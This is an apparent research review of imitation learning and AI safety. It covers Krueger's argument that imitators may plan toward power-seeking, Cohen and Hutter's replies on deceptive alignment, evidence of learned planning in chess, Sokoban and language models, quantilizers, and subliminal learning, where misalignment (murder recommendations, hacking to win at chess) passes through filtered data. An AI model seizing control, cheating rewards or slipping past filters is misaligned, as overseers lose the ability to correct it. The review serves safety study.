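A system that learns by trial and error can do damage while it is learning. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) studied networks with fixed weights that must learn a new task while keeping the total penalty for unsafe behavior in each attempt below a limit. An earlier safe version of algorithm distillation, trained on the histories of a learner under such a limit, had often failed to adapt. For instance, it rarely reached the goal when steering a simulated car.

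Kwon and colleagues replaced the learner with a teacher that works in two phases. It first searches for the hidden task, exploring more aggressively when more of the budget remains. After its first reward (or, in running tasks with a hidden speed limit, its first cost), an expert takes over and performs as well as it can within the remaining budget. The teacher has only the information the student will have. Its budget varies from one history to the next, so the data show how behavior should change when the budget is smaller.

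They also added a correction that operates while the student is acting. A second output of the network predicts the immediate cost $\hat{c}(a)$ of each action, and the system changes the student's action probabilities to

$$\pi_\lambda(a) \propto \pi(a)\, e^{-\lambda \hat{c}(a)}.$$

Suppose the student would take a risky action with probability 0.6 and a safe one with probability 0.4, and their predicted costs are 1 and 0. With $\lambda = 1$, the probability of the risky action falls to 0.36. The multiplier $\lambda$ starts at zero, rises after an attempt that exceeds the cost budget, and falls after one that stays below it, while the network's weights stay fixed.

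The test tasks were all new. In a dark room and in two navigation tasks, goals and hazards were mostly near the center during training and mostly near the edge during testing. The two running tasks had new speed limits. The table compares the distilled student with and without the correction, averaged over three training runs.

| Task | Final return, plain | Final return, corrected | Mean cost, plain | Mean cost, corrected | Over budget, plain | Over budget, corrected |
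|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 0.894 | 0.832 | 3.85 | 3.45 | 22.9% | 18.0% |
| Point robot | 0.173 | 0.164 | 10.04 | 9.69 | 13.9% | 13.7% |
| Car | 0.489 | 0.461 | 14.77 | 11.80 | 20.7% | 16.4% |
| Half-cheetah | 206.7 | 218.5 | 3.70 | 3.59 | 12.3% | 15.8% |
| Ant | 350.9 | 286.4 | 5.55 | 4.08 | 35.6% | 18.4% |

For the point robot and the car, the return is the share of attempts that reach the goal, so the students' ability to adapt ranged from poor to moderate. The corrected student had lower average costs than the plain one in every task, but usually a lower return as well. In the ant task, the correction did not cause the lower cost, since the network that includes it already had a mean cost of 3.54 with the multiplier held at zero, and turning the multiplier on raised this to 4.08. The corrected ant student also exceeded its budget about half as often as the plain one but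 by about twice as much each time, so the average excess was the same.

Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison with the earlier safe version is uneven, because the two differed in their test tasks and number of training tasks. Their results therefore can't establish how much the new teacher helped. The students were also sometimes much less careful than that teacher. In the dark room, the teacher went over budget in about 5% of its attempts and the plain student in 23%. As the ant, the teacher did so in 7% to 13% of its attempts, depending on how good its expert was, and the plain student in 36%. The teacher was run only on the training tasks, so some of the gap may reflect harder test tasks.

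### Goals that nobody supplied

There is less evidence about unprompted goals. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used rewards to train 108 agents to find a particular colored shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Some then learned to find a second object. In the test mazes, each agent met two objects at once, and often it had trained on neither. Its training had not specified whether it should prefer, say, a blue ring to a green diamond.

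The agents had consistent preferences. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the chance of choosing one object over another depends only on the difference between their scores. If three objects score 2, 1 and 0, the agent should choose the first over the second 73% of the time and the first over the third 88% of the time. In 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. The preferences usually followed the shape of the trained object more than its color. Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second, even for features that the second goal lacked.

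So training can leave a policy with preferences that nobody chose. But Brown and Young could largely predict these preferences from the agents' training. A simple tendency to go to whatever looks most like the things that used to bring reward would also explain them. An agent that did this would have consistent preferences without having formed a goal of its own. The experiment did not test whether an agent would find a new way to reach its favorite object or give up reward to reach it. The agents also learned from reward, so they are only indirect evidence about policies that imitate a teacher.

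### The textbook from 2100

Millidge considers prompting a text predictor for a textbook from 2100 on how to align AI, a case in which the prompt supplies the goal. No human has written such a textbook, and he argues that a text predictor can't provide it "even in theory", because an ideal predictor would return only human speculation. He allows that a model might be capable enough to work out a solution but not yet accurate enough to predict the human speculation instead.

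The argument is sound about authorship but weaker about content, because the data can lack a text and still determine what it should contain. The network that learned addition from 992 problems correctly answers sums that were not in its data, because the examples follow a rule that covers them. An ideal predictor fails at the textbook because people writing about an unsolved problem usually get it wrong, and it predicts their mistakes too. How far the argument applies depends on whether the patterns in human writing extend to the answer.

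Repeated sampling can also find outputs that a predictor rarely produces. If one attempt in a million contained a correct proof, a million independent attempts would have a 63% chance of including at least one, and a program that checks proofs could pick it out. The combined system would be a direct optimizer searching through a predictor's outputs. Developers could then train the model on the successes until it produced such proofs more readily. This approach suits mathematics because computers can check proofs, but nobody has a comparable checker for a textbook on alignment.

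AI systems proved open mathematical results in 2026. No mathematician had written these proofs, so the textbook example does not show that systems built on text prediction are limited to what people already know.

But these systems are not pure imitators. As Brown and Young note, developers of frontier models also use reinforcement learning on answers that a computer can check. That training rewards a proof for being correct, whether or not a person would have written it. The models also reason at length before they answer, and Millidge regards step-by-step reasoning in language models as a basic form of direct optimization. The proofs therefore don't refute his claim, which is about pure imitation. A direct test would use a model trained only to predict human text. The model would have to solve problems that were still unsolved when its training data ended, without extended reasoning or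 selection among many attempts.

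## Copies that learn to plan

Much of the case for amortized policies depends on the network not doing its own search. Millidge acknowledged that training might produce a network that does search, and such a network could re-plan around an obstacle as its teacher would. Copying a planner may make this more likely, because the planning process may be the shortest description of the planner's choices.

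### Krueger's argument

This worry is older than Millidge's post. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, set it out in three steps:

1. A flexible model that prefers simple explanations, trained to imitate a person's decisions, should learn a good approximation of the process behind them, and that process involves planning.
2. The model probably won't learn exactly the right process.
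3. It may therefore plan toward goals that people don't share. Such a planner is likely to have instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources, and so to be dangerous.

The first step rests on the intuition that a planning procedure and a goal can account for decisions in every situation with a shorter description than a table, which needs a new row for each situation. In the comments on the post, Krueger traced the core of the argument to this intuition. He also pointed out that the teacher need not be a person, as long as long-range planning describes its decisions well.

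Krueger illustrates the second step with a person who plans only a limited number of steps ahead. The model might learn to plan without learning the limit. Suppose a warehouse robot earns 1 point per step for ordinary work. It could instead spend 10 steps taking control of the building's other machines, earning nothing, and then earn 2 points per step. If the robot plans 15 steps ahead, ordinary work earns 15 points and taking control earns 10, so it keeps working. If it plans 100 steps ahead, ordinary work earns 100 points and taking control earns 180, so it takes control.

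If the recorded decisions include no such opportunity, the limited and unlimited planners may agree on all of them, and a preference for simplicity then favors the unlimited one. In the ideal imitator described earlier, each extra bit halves a program's starting weight. If stating the limit takes 7 bits, the unlimited planner starts with 128 times the weight of the limited one. A single recorded decision on which they differ could rule out the unlimited planner.

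Krueger was unsure how much the argument matters, for several reasons. People may base decisions on information that the model lacks, in which case the model may learn something quite different. Small mistakes in the imitation may be harmless. Developers could also choose a family of models that can't represent planning. One commenter suggested training a second network to tell the imitator from the person. This network should detect any attempt by the imitator to seize control of the laboratory. Krueger replied that he didn't expect such a reliable detector to be available in time.

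### Learned optimizers

Krueger later added that his post can be read as an argument that imitation is especially likely to produce "mesa-optimization". Evan Hubinger and four colleagues introduced that term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). As Hubinger explained on the podcast AXRP, a mesa-optimizer is a trained model that itself searches through plans or actions according to some objective, which may differ from the one used in training. He expects training to favor such models because search is fairly simple and generalizes well. He also stressed that nobody can identify a mesa-optimizer from its behavior in training, since a model that uses rules of thumb could produce the same results there and differ only in new situations. Krueger's argument adds a reason to expect search from imitation in particular, which is that the decisions in the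 data came from a planning process.

### Cohen and Hutter's replies

Cohen and Hutter (2025) give the most detailed response in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. Their main argument is that no person has ever taken control of humanity, so a good imitator of people wouldn't either. They restate Krueger's argument as the claim that "accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would", so an imitator will adopt the simpler idea and pursue X by seizing every available resource.

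Their first objection is that the data would rule this out. Even someone who agonizes for hours over the wording of a paper doesn't first take over the world to make sure it turns out well. An imitator clever enough to take over the world should be able to tell these two kinds of effort apart.

They also consider the possibility that people happened to act optimally in a few contexts. The imitator has to explain the whole dataset, and "do what a person would do, except in contexts A, B and C, where you should do what is optimal" is a more complicated explanation than "do what a person would do". They also address the worry that training might settle on an explanation that is only almost right. They reply that training scores an explanation by its own fit to the data, so if a small change would improve the fit, a good learning algorithm will probably make it.

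These replies are strong when a network learns from people, because people constantly show the limits of their planning by passing up long investments and stopping when a result is good enough. The replies are less conclusive about what happens during training. A network could learn to plan before it learned how people limit their plans, and it would then be more dangerous halfway through training than at the end.

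Cohen and Hutter also answer an argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky, which they call the rational subroutine argument. According to this argument, an imitator that can simulate people working out how to achieve their ends must contain a subroutine that does this kind of reasoning, and the subroutine will discover that controlling people is the best way to achieve its own ends, and will do it. Cohen and Hutter reply that predicting people requires only the slightly lazy reasoning that people do. They add that working out a plan doesn't carry it out. If the subroutine works out which emails would get a computer factory built, the factory won't be built unless something sends them, and nothing in the argument suggests that the imitator would.

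### When the teacher is a planner

Cohen and Hutter briefly consider a dataset in which every action is optimally planned. They set it aside because people generally can't recognize optimal plans, so it is unclear how anyone could assemble such a dataset. But a planner can produce something close to it without anyone having to recognize optimal plans. Stockfish's 15.3 billion move evaluations and the games that Leela's developers use for training are examples.

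With such data, most of the replies are no longer convincing. A single rule, "search for the best action by this objective", explains every record. If the planner never had a chance to seize power, the lack of a seizure in the records is not evidence against a rule that would lead to one. And the imitator does carry out the plans it works out, because it is trained to output the action that the planner chose.

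Krueger's second step, in which the network learns a person's planning process slightly wrong, is also unnecessary when the teacher is a planner with a flawed objective. Even a network that recovers that planner's process exactly is dangerous.

A similar point applies to Cohen and Hutter's answer to deceptive alignment, the idea that a planner with its own goals could form inside an imitator and behave well until training ends. They argue that another part of the network would have to do the imitating, leaving the planner only to approve the result. They write that "a rock could do that" and conclude that training would replace the planner with something more useful. This is a good reason to doubt that an idle planner would survive, but it doesn't apply to planning that produces the network's predictions, which training would preserve and improve.

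None of this contradicts Cohen and Hutter's thesis, which is about imitating people. The teacher also has to be dangerous for the copy to inherit any danger, and a network that perfectly reconstructed Leela's search would still only choose chess moves. Experiments are needed to determine whether training on a planner's choices produces planning.

### Looking ahead in chess

Leela's network is a good test case because its developers trained it on games that an earlier network played with tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Erik Jenner and colleagues asked whether the network considers its own next move when it chooses the current one. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solves and a weaker network doesn't. In each puzzle, the player makes a winning move, the opponent replies, and the player follows up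 with the third move of the sequence.

Their main method was activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board, for instance with one piece removed. They then copied the network's internal numbers for a single square from the altered run into the original run and measured how much the network's preference for the winning move fell. They chose alterations that changed the network's preference but hardly affected the weaker network, to pick out calculations the weaker one could not do.

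The square where the third move would land was unusually important. Patching it in a middle layer lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the square where the first move lands, which obviously matter, patching the most influential other square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to take 50% down to about 37%.

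Jenner and colleagues also found a component that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal numbers as input, to predict the third move's destination. It was right 92% of the time. The same kind of probe was right only 15% of the time on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe's accuracy depended on what the network had learned.

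This is convincing evidence of look-ahead in hard tactical positions, which is all that Jenner and colleagues claim. They tested one line of play per puzzle, so their experiments can't show that the network compares alternatives, as a search does. The effects were also weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move. In a follow-up study, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) reports that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several possible continuations, though the extent varies greatly with the position.

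### Planning in Sokoban

The fullest evidence of internal planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agents studied learned from reward, with no planner to copy and no built-in model of the game. Their network has three layers with memory, which it runs three times before each move.

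Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe was given only the 32 numbers that a layer stored for that square, yet these probes did far better than probes given the board itself. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

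The agent extended these routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes changed them when the first route turned out to be blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps before moving, its plans improved. During training, the agent began to benefit from extra time at about the same point as it began to form clear internal plans.

To test whether the plans controlled behavior, they built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They then used the directions that the probes had learned to alter the network's internal numbers to represent the long route. They counted an attempt as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the attempts with random probes.

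| Layer altered | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Success rates varied widely among the random probes, but they were much higher for the trained probes, especially in the last layer. Bush and colleagues also give examples of the agent forming plans in levels where walls appear and disappear, which is close to the re-planning that makes planners hard to contain.

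In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in a similar agent. Its three layers store 96 grids of numbers, called channels, with one number per square of the board. In 59 of them, a high number means that a box or the agent will move in a particular direction from that square. Erasing the values these 59 channels carried over from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. The larger number of channels explains only part of this gap, because erasing a random 37 of the 59 still cut the share by 41.3%.

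The network's connections extend a route one square at a time, from both ends. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The same connections carry these back along the route, erasing its last few steps so that another route can emerge. If two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. Knowing this, Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened the route-extending connections by a factor of 1.4, after which an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 level.

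Taufeeque and colleagues describe the agent as a mesa-optimizer with a slightly wrong objective. In training, it lost 0.1 points for every step, but the numbers that represent its plans don't reflect a route's length. The agent still tends to take short routes, because a short route usually connects a box to a target before a long one does. By exploiting this, the researchers got the agent to take the longer of two routes. They call the discrepancy benign, which is true in Sokoban. It also shows that Krueger's second step can happen in practice, since training produced a working planner whose standard for comparing plans differed from the reward.

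The chess and Sokoban results don't settle whether a network learns to plan by copying a planner. Leela's network did learn by copying, but the evidence that it looks ahead is stronger than the evidence that it runs a full search. The Sokoban agents plan by any reasonable definition, but they weren't trained to copy a planner. Together, the results make it plausible that a network would learn to plan from a planner's choices if it had enough layers or repeated steps to carry out the planning.

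### Planning a rhyme

Language models bear more directly on Krueger's original case, because they learn first from human text. Researchers often test them for planning with rhyming couplets. If the first line ends with "grab it", a model can write the second line word by word and look for a rhyme at the end, or choose "rabbit" early and build the line toward it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended differently.

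Later studies disagree about how common this is. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) found that planning increases with size in Alibaba's Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. For example, a model that is about to write "accountant" may already represent that word when it chooses "an" over "a". But in couplets, even the larger models seldom planned far ahead.

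Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, distinguished what a model represents from what it uses. In all three model families they tested, probes could read information about the coming rhyme at the end of the first line. But when they altered that information, only one model, Google's Gemma-3-27B, changed its rhyme to match. The others kept referring back to the word they had to rhyme with. A successful probe therefore doesn't establish that a model is planning. Even when a model does plan, choosing a rhyme a few words ahead is very different from the long-range planning in Krueger's argument.

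### Bundles of rules instead of an algorithm

Krueger's first step assumes that a learner will find the simple process behind its data. Arithmetic is a useful test because the method taught in schools takes only a few lines to describe. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four language models answer short problems such as 226 − 68. They replaced individual neurons' outputs with their outputs on a different problem and recorded which replacements changed the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to account for most of the correct answers.

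Most of these neurons follow crude rules. One responds when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and makes all the numbers in that range more likely, while others respond to other patterns in the numbers. No single rule gives the answer, but 158 fits several of them, so it becomes the most likely output. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to rules of this kind, and found that the same mechanism explained most of the models' accuracy from early in training.

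So a network can learn to produce the results of a simple procedure without learning the procedure. This counts somewhat against Krueger's first step, but sums are a tiny part of what language models train on, and the addition network described earlier did generalize well. Arithmetic also doesn't require choosing between courses of action.

Many networks probably combine the two. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) cites a network trained on the board game Othello, which keeps an internal record of the board but also relies on various brittle rules. Sandmann and colleagues showed that the late layers of Leela's network sometimes override a winning move that look-ahead has found.

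### What a test for internal search can show

If a copy contains a search, it can re-plan, which adds to any dangers it has already inherited. How serious this added danger is depends on which actions the search covers and what it can predict. The Sokoban agent can plan around a new wall, but its plans contain only steps and pushes, so it could not plan around a programmer's attempt to intervene. The danger would be more serious in a copy whose search covered emails and payments.

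Finding a search process inside the copy can also help developers, because it may show what the copy is about to do. In Sokoban, researchers read an agent's next several moves from its internal activations and changed those moves before the agent made them. Nobody can yet do this for a large general-purpose model.

A failure to find search is harder to interpret, because probes and patching test for a particular representation in a particular place. Jenner and colleagues succeeded partly because they guessed correctly that Leela's network stores future moves on the squares where they land. A network may also search only occasionally, in situations the test doesn't include.

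Even if a developer could prove that a copy never searches, the copy could still do harm. The forum post *Malign generalization without internal search* describes a hypothetical lunar lander that trained only on red landing pads and learned fixed rules for steering toward red ground. If someone paints a crater red, the lander will steer skillfully into it. The post adds that an agent with fixed top-level rules could call on powerful subroutines, some of which search. A developer could then find the search, confirm that its objective is harmless, and miss the faulty rule that decides when to run the search.

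Hubinger objected that choosing between objectives by a fixed rule is still optimization. He also thought that a system needs optimization to be capable enough in new situations to pose a serious risk, though he was "pretty uncertain" about that. He may well be right about new situations, where a system without search has to rely on rules that happen to carry over. In familiar situations, the copy only has to repeat what the planner's search already found. Proving that a copy never searches would not change the inheritance bound of $p - e$.

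## The choice of what is copied

Since a close copy is nearly as safe as its teacher, developers could choose a teacher they trust, such as a human. They could also keep the dangerous planner as the teacher and remove its worst choices before the student learns from them.

### Imitating people

Cohen and Hutter base their case for imitating people on two observations. Nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they had such control. An imitator that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be easy to tell apart from any real person. Training pushes the imitator toward being indistinguishable from people, so Cohen and Hutter put the burden of proof on anyone who predicts a catastrophe. They want regulators to restrict agents that plan over the long term, and not to delay this by imposing the same requirements on imitators.

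One critic objected that the first observation shows only what people have been *able* to do. Many people have wanted more power than they could get, and there is no data on what someone would do if they suddenly became able to rule everyone else. A defender answered that most people's ambitions level off. Someone who receives \$10 million can live well on it and has little reason to take risks to reach \$10 trillion. People also tend to gain power gradually, so a good imitator would not seize it all at once, and it would have to contend with many other imitators. The critic was unconvinced and would have been surprised if fewer than 10% of people given the chance to take \$10 trillion without broad consent would do so.

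The critic still expected imitators to be safe because they would be weak, not because people are restrained. That reason could fail if developers ran a thousand copies of an imitator at a hundred times human speed, since the copies would have opportunities that no person in the data ever had. A perfect imitator of the whole population would also reproduce its minorities, so if one person in ten would seize power in some situation, the imitator would do so in one run in ten. The observation about extinction is stronger because it concerns what people want, and the critic agreed that most people don't want extinction, but it doesn't rule out tyranny.

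Cohen and Hutter also answer arguments that an imitator could become dangerous even if the people it imitates are harmless. The writer Gwern Branwen imagined a text model that treats its own past output as the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI, and continues the story until the AI takes over. Cohen and Hutter reply that the model would write what a human author would write, and that no human author knows a takeover plan that would work in the real world.

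Yudkowsky argued that accurate prediction requires decisions about what to think about, and that a component that makes them might seize resources in order to predict better. The reply is that the component's decisions have only ever affected the computation it belongs to. The simplest model of its actions that fits this experience covers their effects only until the prediction is produced, so the component has no reason to expect that it could seize resources.

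Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, suggested that an imitator might give weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings in some other world are producing its data and will later slip in outputs that serve their own ends. He considers this possible, but not likely. Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings would have to pick our world out of all the worlds they might want to influence. A hypothesis that specifies our world within the same collection, but leaves out the beings, is simpler and explains the data equally well. This reply and the one to Yudkowsky both depend on the imitator having a strong preference for simple explanations, and real networks have only a rough version of that preference.

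### Keeping unlikely events unlikely

The guarantee that a copy's risk is at most $p + e$ is not much use in unfamiliar situations, where nobody knows $e$. The cautious imitator described earlier avoids this problem by asking a person what to do when its plausible hypotheses disagree. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) proves that an event that would be unlikely enough with the teacher acting the whole time stays unlikely with the imitator acting. Earlier theorems about imitation assumed that the environment restarts, which for a driving system would mean getting a new car after every crash, but this theorem doesn't need that assumption.

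The imitator starts with a list of weighted hypotheses about the teacher and updates the weights whenever it sees the teacher act. At each step it ranks the hypotheses by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. If the weights are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and $\alpha$ is 0.05, the second hypothesis stays because 0.09 is about 9% of 0.99, but the third drops out because 0.01 is 1% of the total. With a smaller $\alpha$, the imitator keeps more hypotheses and so asks more questions.

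While the true hypothesis stays on the list, an action can be more likely than under the teacher only because the imitator sometimes asks for help and the teacher then chooses that action. In the alarm example, suppose the first hypothesis is true, so people leave with probability 0.10. The imitator leaves on its own with probability 0.10. It also asks with probability 0.20, and the person then leaves one time in ten, which brings the total to 0.12. In general, if the imitator asks with probability $\theta$, no action becomes more than $1 + \theta$ times as likely as under the teacher. That factor is at most 2, so over ten steps the probability of an event that is one in a billion under the teacher can rise to at most about one in a million, and an event the teacher would never cause stays impossible.

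Doubling at every step would soon make the guarantee worthless, so for long runs the questions have to become rare. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda show that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \theta_t^3\right] \le |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right),$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of available actions and $w$ is the starting weight of the true hypothesis. They use this to bound the probability of a bad event over a run of any length.

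With two actions, $w = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, the right-hand side is about $5 \times 10^{11}$. For a run of 100 steps, the theorem's bound on the probability of a bad event falls below 1 only if the event's probability under the teacher is less than about $10^{-74{,}000}$. The simple doubling argument requires only about $10^{-30}$, and in this example it gives the better bound until a run exceeds a trillion steps. The theorem shows that safe imitation without restarts is possible in principle, but its bound is too loose to certify a real system as safe.

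The imitator did much better in a simulation, where it stood in for a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation has four yes-or-no features, such as a Michelin star, and each client wants each feature a third of the time, two thirds of the time or always. That gives $3^{12}$ (about half a million) hypotheses about the agent. Clients quit when the evidence shows that somebody is getting their preferences wrong. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, no client quit, and the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations.

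The guarantee has demanding assumptions. One of the hypotheses has to describe the teacher exactly, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede is often unrealistic for a real person. The true hypothesis may also drop off the list, with a probability of up to $\alpha/w$, so $\alpha$ has to be far below $w$, and nobody knows $w$. If the true description of the teacher is ten bits longer, $w$ falls by a factor of about a thousand, and reducing $\alpha$ to match multiplies the bound on the number of questions by about a trillion. Watching the teacher for a while before acting can raise $w$ considerably. Neither the teacher nor the surroundings may react to whether a person or the imitator chose an action, and the teacher must always be available to answer.

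Computation is a further obstacle. The imitator becomes computable if its hypotheses include only programs that run in time proportional to the length of their input. But there are more than $10^{30}$ programs of 100 bits, and a program that describes a person's behavior would surely be much longer.

### Quantilizers

A perfect imitator is only as capable as its teacher. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as a compromise between imitating people and maximizing an objective (summarized in MIRI's *New paper*, 2015). A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution $\gamma$ over actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the distribution, and picks an action at random from that fraction.

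Discarding the rest makes each remaining action $1/q$ times as likely as before. For any harm $c$ that is never negative, the expected harm therefore satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c].$$

Suppose a person has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a market crash, and $q$ is 0.01. The quantilizer's chance is then at most one in ten thousand ($10^{-6}/0.01 = 10^{-4}$). This bound holds however badly the designers specified the objective. A maximizer with the same objective would cause the crash every time if doing so scored highest.

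Taylor also proved that no strategy with the same guarantee achieves higher expected utility. For example, neither best-of-100 sampling nor a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ makes any answer more than 100 times as likely as under the original distribution. On average, the answer picked by best-of-100 sampling beats 99.0% of that distribution, while the quantilizer's pick beats 99.5%. Developers can amortize a quantilizer by ranking recorded demonstrations and training a student model on the best ones.

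An agent that settles for "good enough" might still build a maximizer, because doing so is a good way to get an acceptable result. MIRI points out that a quantilizer would rarely do this if the action is very unlikely under the base distribution $\gamma$.

For some harms, one in ten thousand is still far too high, and the risk accumulates. Over 10,000 independent decisions, the person's chance of causing at least one crash is about 1%, while the quantilizer's could be as high as 63%. The bound is weaker still when a harm takes several steps and each step is quantilized separately. If a disaster requires two unusual actions in a row, each with a probability of one in a thousand, the person causes it one time in a million. Quantilizing each step can raise both probabilities to one in ten, and the risk of disaster to one in a hundred. Quantilizing over complete two-step plans would keep that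 risk to one in ten thousand.

The guarantee also depends on $\gamma$ being accurate. If $\gamma$ comes from a network that gives a 1% chance to something people never do, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ may do it every time. KL penalties have the same weakness when the base policy is an imperfect imitator. The cap applies to good actions as well as bad ones. If a person would find the solution to a problem one time in a million, this quantilizer will find it at most one time in ten thousand.

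### Filtering a planner's choices

If people can't demonstrate a task well enough, developers may want to copy a planner but leave out its harmful choices. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* suggests something similar for a language model that has learned to cheat its reward. Developers would first fine-tune the model to stop cheating on a set of tasks, then remove any answers in which it still cheats and train a new model on the rest.

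The objection mentioned earlier is that this may be as hard as pruning the planner's search. Both require a test that recognizes harmful plans, and developers who have one could give it to the planner directly. But a harmful plan is much more likely to get past the test when the planner uses it during search. Suppose the test misses 1% of harmful plans, and a planner has 1,000 harmful plans that score higher than its best acceptable one. If the misses are independent, about ten harmful plans pass, and the planner takes the highest-scoring of them. The chance that the test catches all 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000. If the planner instead chooses without the test, and developers apply it to the records afterwards, each harmful record has only a 1% chance of getting through.

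That advantage disappears if developers rerun the planner until something passes the test, because they are then searching for the test's mistakes. They may be tempted to do so because deleting a record leaves the student with no example of what to do in that situation. To supply a good example, developers need the planner's best acceptable choice, and finding it means pruning the search after all. Deletion does little damage when the student can learn from safe choices in similar situations instead. It helps least when the planner does harm in nearly every situation of some kind, since it then removes nearly all the evidence about how to behave there.

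A test of individual records can also miss a plan whose steps each look harmless, such as twenty small purchases that add up to a dangerous stockpile.

### Traits that pass through a filter

Removing every harmful record may not be enough, because a student can pick up traits that are not visible in its training data. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, call this subliminal learning. They instructed a small version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. After discarding anything that wasn't a properly formatted list, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the results. Although its fine-tuning data contained only numbers, the student named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

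Harmful traits passed from teacher to student in the same way. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned the full GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which is known to make a model misbehave much more widely. They banned 34 numbers with dark associations, such as 666, from its number lists. A student trained on the remaining lists gave misaligned answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. In a more realistic test, the same teacher wrote its reasoning on school math problems. A filter removed 56% of these solutions, including every wrong answer and anything that looked suspicious. A student trained on the rest still gave misaligned answers, some recommending murder, about 8% of the time.

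A model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows how this can happen. Suppose its liking for owls depends only on $a$, while the numbers it writes depend on $a + 2b$. Making the teacher like owls raises $a$ by 0.1, which also raises $a + 2b$ by 0.1. A student that starts from the same weights must raise $a + 2b$ by the same amount to match the teacher's numbers. Gradient descent changes both weights in proportion to their effect on the numbers, so $a$ rises by 0.02 and $b$ by 0.04. The student therefore gains a fifth of the teacher's added liking for owls without any data about owls.

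Cloud and colleagues prove a general version. If teacher and student start from the same weights and the teacher takes one small training step, a small step by the student toward the teacher's outputs, on any data, never moves the student away from the teacher's new trait and, except in a special case, moves it closer.

The shared starting point is essential. In a model whose numbers depended on $-a + 2b$, the same training would lower $a$. In the experiments, traits passed reliably between copies of the same model but not between different models, except for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share a starting point. Showing a model the teacher's numbers in its prompt, without training on them, had no effect. This is good evidence that the numbers contain no hidden message that any reader could decode.

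Later work found that more complicated traits can also pass from teacher to student. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained one teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. They steered another to cheat in a chess game that it could win only by hacking, for instance by overwriting the position. Both teachers' students were trained only on lists of numbers.

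| Trait | Student's training data | Comparison | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the owl as favorite animal | Numbers | 12% before training | Over 60% |
| Misaligned answers | Numbers | Under 1% with other teachers | About 10% |
| Misaligned answers | Correct math solutions | Under 1% with other teachers | About 8% |
| Counting letters correctly | Answers to unrelated requests | 27.3% before training | 59.8% |
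| French after a woman's name | Numbers | 0% after a man's name | 23.5% |
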